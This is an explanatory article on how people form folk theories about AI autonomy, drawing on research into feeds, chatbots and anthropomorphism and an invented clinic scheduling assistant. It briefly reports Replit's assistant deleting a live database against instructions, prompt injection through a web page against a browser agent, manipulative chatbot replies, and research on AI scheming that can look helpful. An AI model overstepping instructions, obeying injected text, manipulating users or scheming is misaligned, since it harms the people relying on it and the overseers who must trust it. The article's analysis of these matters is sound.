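# How communities form beliefs about the autonomy of AI systems they depend on

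## What it means to believe that an AI system acts on its own

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a good deal of work that people used to do, or at least start. They draft clinical notes, answer customers, edit files and rebook appointments. Most people affected by the results never see the work being done. A nurse sees the roster, and a patient sees a text message with a new time. They have to work out for themselves how the system produced it, usually by exchanging observations with others in the same position. Their explanations are folk theories, informal accounts of how a system works that people use to predict it and decide how to act. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, an overview of the psychology, calls such beliefs "Theory of Machine" and notes that they can shape behavior even when they are technically wrong.

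Some of these beliefs concern autonomy, meaning how far a system starts, chooses and completes actions without a person asking for or approving each one. The issue arises most sharply with agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, files or code. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents and cautioned that their own use of words like "choose" is shorthand for computation. By "autonomy" they mean automation without a human in the loop, not independent will. A receptionist who complains that the booking software "does things on its own" may mean only that it acts without human involvement, or may also believe it has a will of its own.

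### Four claims in one sentence

"It acts on its own" bundles together at least four claims:

- The system starts actions that nobody asked for.
- It works through long chains of steps without anyone's approval.
- It has goals of its own.
- It hides what it does.

Any of these can be true while the others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Unasked action is the least mysterious of them. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, read the code of twelve open-source projects for AI companions and assistants. Several contain a "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the language model even when the user has sent nothing. In a companion called pulse, each heartbeat offers the model a choice of exploring, creating something, contacting the user or resting. The code supplies the occasion and the model's output fills it. Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten people who had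 built or modified companions. One had mentioned in passing a school she regretted not attending, and after a scheduled wake-up her agent searched the school's website. She had programmed the waking, she said, but what to do was something the agent "decided at that moment". As a description of the mechanism this is accurate, since the code did leave that choice open. It gives no support to the further idea that the agent wished for anything. (Ten interviewees, nine of whom described their agents as romantic partners, are of course no guide to how common her view is.)

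AI systems can work without approval to different degrees. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades autonomy by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Another rough measure is how long a system works before stopping. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that the company's coding agent typically worked for about 45 seconds at a time, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Users grant much of this autonomy. Newcomers let the agent proceed with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, so a person who has stopped approving each step may still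 be watching.

Whether a system has its own goals is much harder to settle. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a standard definition, under which a decision is directed at a goal to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimizing for that goal" predicts the decision well. By this definition, a mouse that keeps heading for the cheese in a maze has the cheese as its goal. But if the cheese is removed, every route becomes equally good, so aimless wandering fits the hypothesis as well as a determined search would. When the cheese is there, the mouse's walk toward it fits a desire for this cheese, for any cheese, or for an end to hunger. The paper concludes that no objective measure of goal-directedness exists, and that such tests show only how well a formal model fits the system. Even if that is right, people can still check whether the system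 keeps pushing toward an outcome after they have changed the instructions that led to it. If it does, the cause may as easily be a badly applied instruction as a goal.

People too readily accuse AI agents of hiding what they do, the most serious of the four charges, because much of what agents do goes unreported. OpenClaw, one of the assistants whose code Feng and colleagues read, has an optional "dreaming" job that condenses recent material into a lasting memory file without notifying the user. Another, Sentient, revises its records about the user while the user is away. The user returns to an assistant that answers differently and doesn't explain why. In both cases the developers built no notification, and nothing is being concealed. Commercial products often lack such reporting too: 12 of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index offered no usage monitoring, or only a warning when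 users hit a limit. Showing concealment would require evidence such as a false report, or behavior that changes when the system has signs that someone is watching. In February 2026, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* called the evidence for deliberate "AI scheming" limited and often anecdotal. It also warned that a system with bad objectives could look helpful because being helpful serves those objectives, so good behavior can't rule out scheming either.

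### Capability, reliability and consciousness

People often judge a system's autonomy by how clever it seems. Feng and colleagues treat the two as separate, because a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action or let a simple calculator process run unsupervised. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, also records a scale by Morris and colleagues on which higher levels of autonomy come with greater capabilities. The two views are compatible if capability limits how much autonomy a system can use, while design and permissions determine how much it has. Either way, the quality of a system's answers tells staff little about what it may do unsupervised.

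Reliability is a separate property. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of their twelve measures, outcome consistency, is useful for thinking about odd behavior. It equals (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successes when an agent runs the same task several times. A task that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. Eight successes in ten give 0.36, and five in ten give 0. An agent with a low score will regularly surprise its users, who can easily mistake its inconsistency for willfulness.

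Consciousness is the attribute people are most likely to mix up with autonomy without noticing. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 2,702 participants, that described an AI as autonomous, as sentient (able to sense and feel), as both or as neither. Describing it as sentient raised its perceived autonomy more than describing it as autonomous raised its perceived sentience. So talk about a chatbot's feelings can lead people to believe that it acts independently, even when nobody has described what it does. Describing an AI as autonomous did more to make it seem threatening than describing it as sentient.

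### The rival causes, and a clinic

When something unexplained happens, people choose among causes they cannot see. The system itself may have done it, or the operator (the organization that builds or runs the system) may have changed something. Another person may have used the system, an ordinary fault may have occurred, or the result may be due to chance.

In an invented example, an outpatient clinic leases a scheduling assistant from a software company. One morning the staff find that eleven appointments moved overnight. Nobody recalls asking for the changes, and by lunchtime they have five explanations.

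| Who | Explanation | Hidden cause | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | The assistant has started rearranging the calendar at night | The system itself | A timer or calendar event set off the run, no person made a request, and the model selected the moves |
| Nurse | The company changed the software and told no one | The operator's hand | A new version or setting dated just before the moves |
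| Office manager | Someone at the sister clinic told it to free up a room | Another person | A request from another account |
| Billing clerk | The calendar link misread the dates | An ordinary fault | Error messages, or moves that all follow one wrong date format |
| Doctor | It had several equally good ways to fill a gap and happened on this one | Chance | Different moves when someone reruns the job from the same starting calendar |

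None of the five is foolish. The nurse is describing a silent update, a change to how a deployed system behaves that is not publicly disclosed. The office manager's "someone" would not even need an account, because in 2025 security researchers showed that text on a malicious web page could work as a command to Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent in Staufer and colleagues' index. Engineers call this prompt injection. Rabanser and colleagues include altered date formats among the disturbances they use to test agents. No one can check the doctor's theory from a single night, because chance shows up only across repeated runs.

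The same symptom can also have different causes in different products. Feng and colleagues compare what an unwanted message would mean in several of the systems they read. In Sentient, where program code holds notifications during quiet hours, it would mean the developer's checks had missed a case. In GAIA, where the only safeguard is a written instruction to end a mistaken background run quietly, it would mean the model had ignored that instruction. In dylan-heartbeat, which sends whatever the model writes unless it outputs a special marker for silence, it may mean everything is working as intended. Causes can also combine. If the clinic's assistant has standing permission to repair conflicts, a misread date could create eleven false conflicts and the assistant could then change the records to resolve them, which would make the billing clerk and the receptionist both partly right.

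Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, and asked them to rate how far each party caused the losses, from 0 to 100. When the user dictated both the goal and the method, the user scored 82 and the AI 62. When the user asked only for money and the AI picked the method, the AI scored about 80 and the user 51. When the AI also set the goal, the scores were 78 and 48, which was not a significant change. Participants therefore assigned about as much cause to an AI that chose only its method as to one that also chose its goal, though believing that an AI picks its own methods is very different from believing that it has its own goals. When a further experiment added a developer who had neglected or ignored safety tests, ratings of the user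 fell and those of the AI hardly changed. Participants knew from the story exactly who did what, while the clinic's staff have to infer it and may reason quite differently, so there is a large limit on what these experiments can show about them.

### Two directions of error

Over-attribution is believing that a system has more autonomy than it has, and under-attribution is believing that it has less. One person can make both errors at once, because each of the four claims can be true or false independently of the others. Suppose the clinic's logs record that a nightly timer started the job and that the model selected which appointments to move. The nurse, who blames the company for every moved appointment, has missed the model's autonomy in selecting them. The receptionist is right that the job started without anyone asking, but if she adds that the assistant likes a tidy calendar and hides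 what it did, nothing in the logs supports her.

Showing that a belief is mistaken takes evidence that addresses the specific claim. A person's request, logged just before the moves, refutes the claim that nobody asked for them, and approval entries for each move refute the claim that nobody approved them. If the rearranging stops when someone removes the instruction to fill gaps, the idea that the assistant has an independent goal becomes much less plausible. Testing a claim that the assistant hid something requires comparing what it reported with a record it could not edit. A missing log entry supports neither side. Saying that the assistant is only a scheduled job doesn't refute the receptionist either, because the schedule explains when the assistant ran but not what it selected.

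Both errors cause problems. According to In-Mind, people who overestimate a chatbot's understanding may rely on it too much, while overly skeptical people may ignore useful help. Beliefs about autonomy can have the opposite effects. Staff who think the assistant is scheming may stop using a harmless tool, while those who think it acts only on request may leave it unchecked. Rabanser and colleagues cite the AI assistant of Replit, a coding platform, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Anyone who had assumed it would act only as told underestimated its autonomy. Both errors differ from poor trust calibration, a mismatch between how much people trust a system and how much it deserves trust, because someone can be wrong about what a system does and still trust it about the right amount.

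### Why dependence matters

A hobbyist with a wrong theory about a chatbot can ignore the mistake or read the code, but a dependent community relies for its work, money or services on a system that it can neither inspect nor easily leave. Hospitals come close to fitting this description. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, surveyed 2,203 US hospitals and estimated that 81% used AI in 2025 and that 53% used it to help with scheduling. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, open with a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, who spends a week looking for anyone on staff able to override the AI scheduler. She finds no one and works the shift she had asked not to work. She cannot inspect the scheduler and could escape it only by changing jobs.

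The "operator" of an AI system can mean the developer, which builds it, or the deployer, which puts it to use. These are often different organizations. In Richwine and colleagues' survey, 88% of hospitals using AI had tools from third-party developers, and 75% had tools from the company that supplies their health-record software. An employer that deploys a system may therefore know little about what it does. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 5% of hospitals surveyed in 2024 did not know whether they used generative AI, even though the questionnaire asked for the person best informed about the hospital's health technology. Among those using predictive models, nearly half did not monitor most of them after putting them into use.

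US hospitals have also lost one source of information about predictive tools. From January 2025, makers of certified health-record software that offered such a tool had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including who built it, what data it learned from and its known risks. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes this as the first federal transparency requirement for these tools. A rule made final on October 26, 2026 ended the requirement, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). But these facts covered how a company built and tested a tool, so the clinic could not have learned from them what its assistant did on Monday night.

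The developer may not know either. Anthropic says that it has a limited view of the systems its customers build on its models, and that an agent that looks autonomous to it may have a human reviewer downstream. Staufer and colleagues find a similar problem in products that let businesses assemble their own agents, where neither the platform nor the business can fully see what the other contributes. At the invented clinic, the software company might have a record of every call to the model without knowing whether the office manager approved the moves. The office manager knows what she approved but has never seen a model call, and the receptionist has only the calendar and what her colleagues tell her.

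## How users build folk theories from what a system shows and says

The receptionist at the clinic has her calendar and her colleagues to help her explain a surprise. Researchers have studied people in a similar position for about a decade, mostly social media users wondering who can see their photos or why a friend's post never appeared. A feed-ranking algorithm, which selects and orders posts, doesn't book appointments or edit files as an agent does. But its users cannot inspect it, it changes without notice, and some of them cannot easily stop using it. Their reasoning is therefore a good guide to how people explain a system from the outside.

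### From a surprise to a theory

Two interview studies trace how users build folk theories. *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews with 28 people aged 19 to 25 in and around an American university about how Facebook, Twitter or Instagram decided who saw their posts. The interviewer noted every factor a participant mentioned, put the factors on cards, and asked the participant to arrange them into a model of the platform. The interviewer then added cards with factors from earlier research to see how readily participants would change their models. For *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (2021), DeVito gave 25 LGBTQ+ users seven weekly exercises, including drawings, a journal and a letter to a chief executive, and then interviewed each of them. She chose this group because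 a post that reaches the wrong people can expose them to anything from exclusion to violence, so they have reason to watch a platform closely.

People usually start theorizing when something breaks an expectation. One of DeVito's participants was getting far fewer reactions than five years earlier and wrote, "Algorithm must have changed or my friends don't get on as much?" Both explanations are sensible, and the participant had no way to tell them apart. People are more likely to notice changes they can see. Everyone in the study reported changes to features, such as new buttons and layouts. All but three also reported a change in some automatic process, though often without recognizing it as one. When DeVito asked specifically for changes to algorithms, slightly under half of the answers were changes to features. If an assistant starts working overnight but its screen looks the same, users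 may therefore have very little to notice.

People then guess how the system works from whatever the platform puts in front of them. Of the 28 people in the 2018 study, 25 drew on their own experience of the platform. An exchange student from Singapore saw that Instagram gave her American friends' posts no priority over those from home, and decided that location didn't matter. Another participant reasoned that content must be a key factor in the Facebook feed because Facebook offered a button to see less content of a certain kind. The button shows that the company collects this preference, but not how the company uses it. Some people also reasoned from what they thought the company wanted, such as advertising money.

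DeVito sorts such guesses into four levels of complexity:

- *Basic awareness*: some automatic system is at work, with no particular effect. One participant called it "internet magic".
- *Causal powers*: the system has a definite effect, such as choosing which posts friends see.
- *Mechanistic fragments*: several factors go into the choice, such as likes and posting time, perhaps with different weights.
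- *Mechanistic ordering*: the factors work in a particular sequence or ranking. If a post collects likes quickly it goes to the top of the feed, and otherwise it goes to a niche audience.

At the clinic, "it moves things around at night" is a theory about causal powers, while "it looks for gaps, then fills them with whoever has the shortest appointment" is a theory about ordering. The more detailed theory isn't necessarily more accurate. DeVito graded how elaborate the theories were without checking them against how the platforms actually worked, and she counted changes whether or not they had really happened.

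Most informal tests are small. Participants with vaguer theories tended to watch and wait, or to play around cautiously after some time had passed. One allowed an hour at most for getting used to any change. At the other extreme, a participant recruited nine friends to find out whether Facebook treated a "love" reaction differently from a "like". They picked five people, five pages and five groups that they had in common. Three of them gave this content only likes, three gave it only loves, three reacted as they normally would and one did not react at all. They charted how often the content came up and concluded that loves made it appear more often. Few people would go to such trouble, and the comparison between likes and loves is a real strength. Still, three people per condition is very few when each of them has a different feed to begin with. (Instagram influencers, whose income depends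 on the ranking, also work out changes collectively.)

Users can draw on other people's advice at any point in forming a theory. Half of the 28 participants combined their own observations with outside information, mainly from friends and the media. One had suspected since high school that likes and comments shaped the Facebook feed, and felt sure of it once a boyfriend, who got the idea from a Reddit post, agreed. But the boyfriend had seen no more of Facebook's code than the participant had, and whoever wrote the post may have been reasoning from the same kind of observation. Participants who relied only on outside information all had below-average internet skills for the group, while those who relied only on what they observed on the platform all had above-average skills.

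Many users revise their theories, but some don't. DeVito and colleagues judged that 17 of the 28 participants held their theories loosely. One of them claimed to understand 10 to 20 percent of how the feed worked, and tripled the number of factors in their model when given the new cards. Eight participants held their theories rigidly, including one who rejected every new card. These eight tended to rely on their own observation of the platform, with little influence from others. Firsthand experience may make people more confident in a theory without improving the theory.

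DeVito's 2021 model adds an account of how users respond when a platform changes. They use a preliminary theory to decide where to look for information, revise the theory based on what they find, and repeat the process. They also decide whether adapting is worth the effort, because participants saw it as work. Their response depended largely on what DeVito calls "platform spirit", the user's idea of what a platform is and what it is for. If a change fit that idea, people generally tried to adapt. If it didn't, most left, or used the platform less if they couldn't leave. A few who were strongly attached to a platform fought back. One believed that Facebook had begun to favor the friends she interacted with most, so she looked up friends she had neglected and liked many of their old posts to confuse the system.

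The clinic's nurse, who can't easily avoid the scheduler, has fewer of these options. She also has patients waiting, and a theory that would take an afternoon to test may persist because nobody has the time.

### Ten theories and a few seams

Some of the best-known evidence comes from *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), a laboratory study in which researchers interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after showing them alternative displays of what the News Feed algorithm had selected. According to Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”*, the researchers' tool showed each user's feed beside everything their friends had posted, along with how often each friend appeared. Fewer than half of the participants had known that an algorithm was choosing what they saw.

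The interviews produced ten theories:

| What the users thought decided the feed | The researchers' name for the theory |
|---|---|
| How much the user interacts with a friend | Personal engagement |
| What the user has hidden or set | Control panel |
| How many people like or comment on a post | Global popularity |
| How much a friend posts | Loud and quiet friends |
| How similar the friend is to the user | Narcissus |
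| How recently the two became friends | Fresh blood |
| Whether the post is text, photo or video | Format |
| Whether the poster made the content | Original content |
| Chance | Randomness |
| An all-seeing Facebook that nobody can fully know | Eye of Providence |

Several of these theories could be true at once. Like the clinic's five explanations, they also point to very different causes. Under the theory of loud friends, other people fill the feed. One participant imagined somebody pasting "free the penguins" repeatedly until it crowded out everything else. Under the Eye of Providence theory, the platform itself is perceptive and powerful. One man concluded from the very liberal posts he saw that Facebook had worked out his politics.

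When the researchers asked how they would take control of their feeds, participants drew only on the personal engagement and control panel theories, which give a user something to do. Eight of the 40 could think of no way to change their feeds. A theory can also be useful without being true, as Quartz illustrates with a 1986 study of home heating. Some people treat a thermostat like a tap, turning it up further to let out more heat. It actually works more like a switch, yet in some cases these people use less energy than those who understand it. Similarly, if the receptionist prints the calendar every evening because she thinks the assistant prowls around at night, she will catch any overnight change, whoever or whatever made it, even if the office manager is right.

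In the study, "seams" are visible hints about what an automated system is doing. Users who saw an interface with seams could quickly develop theories about the algorithm, but theories formed quickly may be inaccurate, and people naturally theorize about whatever the designers chose to display. At the clinic, a useful seam would be a label on each moved appointment showing whether a timer, a person's request or a changed setting had started the move. A label reading only "optimized by AI" would probably lead to worse theories.

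### How common is a theory?

Interviews can establish that a theory exists, how someone arrived at it and what they do because of it, but not how many people hold it. The 40 Facebook users were not a random sample, so an idea from one of them may be widespread or held by no one else. Interviews can also prompt some of the theories they record. Many of those users learned during the study that there was an algorithm to explain, and a person who would normally ignore an odd feed will usually offer some explanation to a researcher who asks.

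Researchers in Germany combined interviews with a survey. They interviewed 30 internet users and identified five folk theories of algorithms, which concerned economic motives, personal interaction, popularity, the sorting of users into categories, and "algorithmic thinking". They then turned the interviewees' explanations into 19 survey statements and presented them to 331 people, with quotas for age, gender and education to match the German population. Four of the five theories were common. Algorithmic thinking was less so, and the researchers attributed this to its inaccurate assumptions about what algorithms can do. Adding a survey gives a much better idea of prevalence than interviews alone. But people can agree with a statement they might not have thought of themselves, so the survey may overstate how many people use a theory in daily life.

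French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, began by collecting metaphors for Facebook's News Feed and Twitter from 3,375 people, rather than giving them ready-made statements. With another 1,547 people, they used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding answers that tend to go together, to group the metaphors into underlying theories. They then repeated the analysis with a further 1,597 people.

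The kinds of theory researchers find depend on the questions they ask. *Folk theories of algorithms* (2020) uses open-ended answers from a representative 2019 survey of Norwegians to examine how people perceive the good and bad consequences of algorithms. Its five theories are that algorithms are confining, practical, reductive, intangible and exploitative. Most of these are judgments about algorithms and would not help anyone predict what a feed will show next. All three surveys predate today's AI agents, so they don't measure how many people think an agent acts on its own.

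### When people can predict an algorithm

Whether folk theories are any good is a separate matter from how common they are. It is easy to suppose that modern AI is simply too complicated for outsiders to predict. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that complexity is the wrong thing to worry about. In their theory, people can predict an algorithm if, and only if, it meets three criteria:

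- It is *available*: the concept it uses comes readily to the user's mind. Likes are available because every post displays them. The time people spend looking at a post is not, because it is hidden.
- It is *compact*: its behavior forms a single idea. Likes, views and shares can merge into "engagement", but likes minus toxicity plus recency remains a jumble.
- It is *aligned*: the person and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way. (This differs from the usual meaning of "AI alignment", which concerns human values and goals.) Sorting by date is well aligned, while sorting by humor is not, because people disagree about what is funny.

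To test this, the researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States and assigned each person one of 25 feed-ranking algorithms, with about 50 people per algorithm. Participants saw political posts from Twitter/X, with highly ranked posts at the top, very low-ranked posts at the bottom, and no explanation of the ranking. They practiced predicting which of two posts the algorithm would rank higher, and learned after each attempt whether they were right. They then made predictions about new pairs without feedback. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

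Participants' predictions were right 85% of the time for algorithms that met all three criteria and 54% of the time for the rest. Even the least predictable of the five algorithms that met the criteria had an accuracy of 79.6%, compared with 61.6% for the most predictable of the other twenty. In a logistic regression that included each criterion, each pair and all three together, only the term for all three was statistically significant. Its coefficient of 1.826 multiplies the odds of a correct prediction by about 6.2, on top of any effects of the criteria singly or in pairs.

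Two of the five predictable algorithms simply sorted posts by likes or by date. The other three used a machine-learning model that rates severe toxicity, GPT-4o's scores for writing quality, and GPT-4o's scores for how factual posts seemed. Participants could predict these rankings without knowing how the models worked inside. Nearly everyone failed to predict an algorithm that only measured commas as a share of all punctuation, because almost nobody thinks about commas when reading a political post.

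Participants who failed usually assumed that the algorithm used familiar signals. Among those whose algorithm ignored engagement, 44% still believed that it used likes, views or something similar. People with completely wrong theories averaged 55% correct, barely better than guessing. But a theory could pass repeated tests and still be wrong about the cause. Two participants whose feed was ranked by first-person pronouns thought that posts 15 to 17 days old were ranked lower, and they got nearly every answer right because the two patterns happened to coincide in the posts they saw.

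When practice questions contradicted their theories, more than 50 participants described adding factors. Their lists included views, retweets, date and whether the post was about Trump or Biden, but didn't explain how these combined. Some combination would probably fit any feed, so the theories were hard to refute and not much use for prediction.

Some of the headline result follows from the definitions. If "aligned" means that a person and an algorithm apply a concept alike, people who find the right concept will predict well. The researchers also decided themselves which algorithms met which criteria. The more informative finding is that people had trouble finding a correct theory but little trouble applying one, since those whose theories fully matched the algorithm were right 97.5% of the time. The task would probably be even harder on real platforms, because the experiment's algorithms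 stayed the same throughout and did not personalize their results.

The clinic's assistant could fail on every count. It might weigh each patient's chance of canceling, which the receptionist's screen doesn't show. It might combine that with room costs and doctors' preferences, or treat as a "conflict" what the staff regard as a normal Monday. An agent whose results vary from run to run is also harder to predict. When Popowski and colleagues mixed random noise into one of their rankings by likes, accuracy fell to just over 60%. Even staff who could predict every overnight move still wouldn't know whether somebody at the software company approves them, so the question of autonomy would remain open. Popowski and colleagues caution that explaining a system and spotting its errors take a different kind of understanding from predicting its output.

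### When the system describes itself

People theorize about chatbots in many of the same ways. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analyzed focus groups in which laypeople discussed how generative AI chatbots work. Participants had theories about where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, how that knowledge is processed, what the chatbot is like and what they could expect of it. They built these theories by trying chatbots out, comparing them to familiar objects and interpreting terms such as "machine learning". Such terms can mislead, because the everyday sense of "learning" may suggest that a chatbot learns from each conversation as a pupil would, and not every chatbot does. Participants heard one another's ideas, so the results are better evidence of how theories form than of how many people hold them.

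Language encourages people to compare AI systems to humans. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, based on interviews in the United States and India, reports that interviewees had no clear vocabulary for how chatbots process information and fell back on words like "thinking". In-Mind adds that beliefs about chatbots form quickly and with little effort because people interact with chatbots through conversation, as they do with each other.

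When a chatbot can act as well as answer, users have to explain its actions too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, had 21 people go through the steps of booking a New York hotel with ChatGPT, using an Expedia plugin, and with Google's Gemini, using Google's own hotel search. Participants then drew where their data went. Their drawings fell into four types, according to the role they gave the chatbot. In one type, it represented its parent company. Participants had simpler and more consistent pictures of ChatGPT's arrangement than of Gemini's, and they trusted it more, even though it involved a second company. The chatbots had responded so inconsistently in pilot sessions that the researchers had to search for prompts that gave fairly stable results. The researchers also stopped all participants just before the booking went through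 and showed them a screenshot of a successful confirmation instead. Most users of an agent have little more than such a confirmation when they judge what it did.

Another difference between chatbots and feeds is that users can ask a chatbot how it works and get a fluent answer in the first person. This matters a great deal for beliefs about autonomy because users then quote the answer as evidence. One ChatGPT user, commenting on an online newsletter, described asking it about personalization and getting many undocumented claims, including that it allows users more or less leeway depending on how mature it perceives them to be. The user admitted that this might be a hallucination, meaning a confident invention, but added that "my experiences are consistent with those claims".

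That is weaker support than it sounds. The participants who blamed the age of posts could have said the same about their theory. The chatbot user is in an even worse position, because the chatbot has just told them what pattern to look for, and they can read almost any refusal or indulgence as a judgment of maturity.

A language model produces statements about itself the same way it produces any other statement, from patterns it learned in training and the text it has been given. That text may include the deployer's instructions, descriptions of tools or a record of earlier actions. How reliable a self-description is therefore depends on the question and on the information the model had.

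| Question to the clinic's assistant | What the answer could draw on | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| What are you allowed to do? | The deployer's instructions, if they list its permissions | The permission settings |
| Did you move these appointments? | A record of the night's run, if the software supplies one | A log that the assistant cannot edit |
| Why did you pick those patients? | Notes from the run, or a plausible reconstruction | Repeated runs with one condition changed |
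| Did the company update you? | Often nothing, unless the instructions mention it | The company's version history |

The assistant's answers can make it seem either less or more autonomous than it is. If the developer doesn't mention the overnight timer in the text that the model receives, the model has no basis for reporting it, and the assistant might tell the receptionist that it acts only on request. That would be false, but not a lie in any ordinary sense. If she instead asks why it likes to rearrange the calendar at night, the reply may build on her assumption that it has such a preference, which would look like a confession.

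Asking the assistant again is a poor way to check its description of itself. If the nurse asks it the same question and gets the same reply, the second reply isn't independent confirmation of the first. If the replies differ, at least one is wrong or incomplete, but the difference doesn't show which. A self-description is most useful when it names something people can look up. If the assistant replies that it was following an instruction to fill gaps before nine o'clock, the office manager can check the settings for that instruction.

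## Why people read intentions into AI systems

People routinely talk about machines as if they had preferences, mostly without harm. A clinic receptionist who asks a scheduling assistant why it likes to rearrange the calendar, for example, is assuming that it likes something. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this habit the intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and working out what those would reasonably lead it to do.

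Dennett described two alternatives to the intentional stance. Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of and how its parts affect one another. Someone taking the design stance predicts from what the thing is for, as a person who sets an alarm clock expects it to ring without knowing what is inside. For the clinic's assistant, the physical stance would mean tracing the computation that led it to move eleven appointments, which nobody could do by hand. The design stance would mean reading the settings and expecting the software to follow them. Someone taking the intentional stance need only say that the assistant wants a full calendar and has noticed a gap on Tuesday, so it will move somebody.

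Reading intentions into a complicated machine can be a good way to predict it. Dennett's standard example was a chess computer. A player can't predict its moves by trying to follow its circuits, but can anticipate many of them by assuming that it wants to win. Problems start when people extend the supposed desire to situations where it has never predicted anything. The assumption that the computer wants to take a player's queen is a good guide to its next move, but not to whether it minds being switched off.

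Philosophers still disagree about whether a system really has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behavior well. Dennett thought that, broadly, it does. But he required the predictions to succeed reliably and in many situations, and the receptionist has seen only one night's results. Many different desires could explain those eleven moves, just as several could explain why Rajcic and Søgaard's mouse heads for the cheese.

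### Cues, prediction and company

People don't take the intentional stance toward every machine. In *On Seeing Human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors that affect how likely people are to anthropomorphize nonhuman things, or attribute human characteristics to them.

One reason people read intentions into AI systems is that they know much more about human minds than about other causes of complicated behavior, so a face, a voice or a fluent sentence brings a human explanation to mind first. They may then correct it if they know a better one. People also need to predict and deal with their surroundings, and this need grows when something behaves unpredictably and when a lot depends on it. The third reason is the wish for company, which may lead lonely people to find it in pets, gadgets or gods.

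At the clinic, the need to predict what the assistant will do probably matters more than the wish for company. The wish for company helps explain attachment to companion chatbots, but few people look to scheduling software for friendship. Dependence strengthens the need to predict. If the assistant moves appointments, the receptionist has to decide whether to call patients tonight or check again in the morning, and she can't avoid the problem by switching to another product. Dependence also leaves her fewer ways to predict what the assistant will do. To take the design stance, she would need some idea of the design, and she has never seen the settings, but she can guess what the assistant wants without seeing them. This link between dependence and attributing intentions is an inference from the theory, which Epley and his colleagues proposed long before anyone worked under an AI agent.

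People who need an explanation may also attribute intentions to someone other than the machine. The clinic's nurse explains the same moves by pointing to what the software company wants. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants manipulative chatbot replies, with cues such as exaggerated agreement or intrusive questions, next to neutral ones. Participants held the companies, the model itself or the users responsible, and often described the responsibility as shared or unclear. Their uncertainty was reasonable because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a developer may build in such behavior to keep people engaged, or it may emerge from training unintentionally.

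### Five minutes of video

Human-like cues can also come from how other people describe a system. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, using three videos modeled on Dennett's three stances. One presented large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit. The third presented them as potential companions with intentions of their own. All three videos were under five minutes long and had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and primer on how the models learn from data.

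In November 2024 the researchers randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of the videos or none. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. They gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not for physiological ones. The effect persisted when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so viewers had drawn some conclusions of their own.

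People were randomly assigned to videos, so the companion video very probably caused the difference. But the difference is modest. Even people who had just watched that video rated emotional capacities, the category that included free will and intentions, near the bottom of the scale. Watching any of the videos also made people more confident in their ratings, whatever those ratings were.

The follow-up, with 604 new participants in August 2025, tested whether the videos also changed people's behavior. For each of eight hard factual questions, participants read a response from a fictitious language model called Theta and then chose between two possible answers. By design, half of Theta's responses were wrong and half contradicted themselves, in every combination. The researchers measured reliance by how often a participant gave the same answer as Theta.

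| Group | First study | Follow-up | Agreed with Theta |
|---|---|---|---|
| No video | 118 | 152 | 75.8% |
| Machine video | 116 | 152 | 75.1% |
| Tool video | 116 | 150 | 74.4% |
| Companion video | 117 | 150 | 76.6% |

(The group sizes that Chen and colleagues give for the first study add up to 467 rather than 470.)

The companion video again led people to attribute greater mental capacities to language models, but overall reliance was almost the same in all four groups. Contradictions in the responses affected reliance far more. Participants agreed with Theta 85% of the time when its response was consistent and 62% when it wasn't. Among those who had seen the machine video, contradictions reduced agreement more sharply, from 87% to 57%. Thinking about a mechanism may have made them more alert to its faults.

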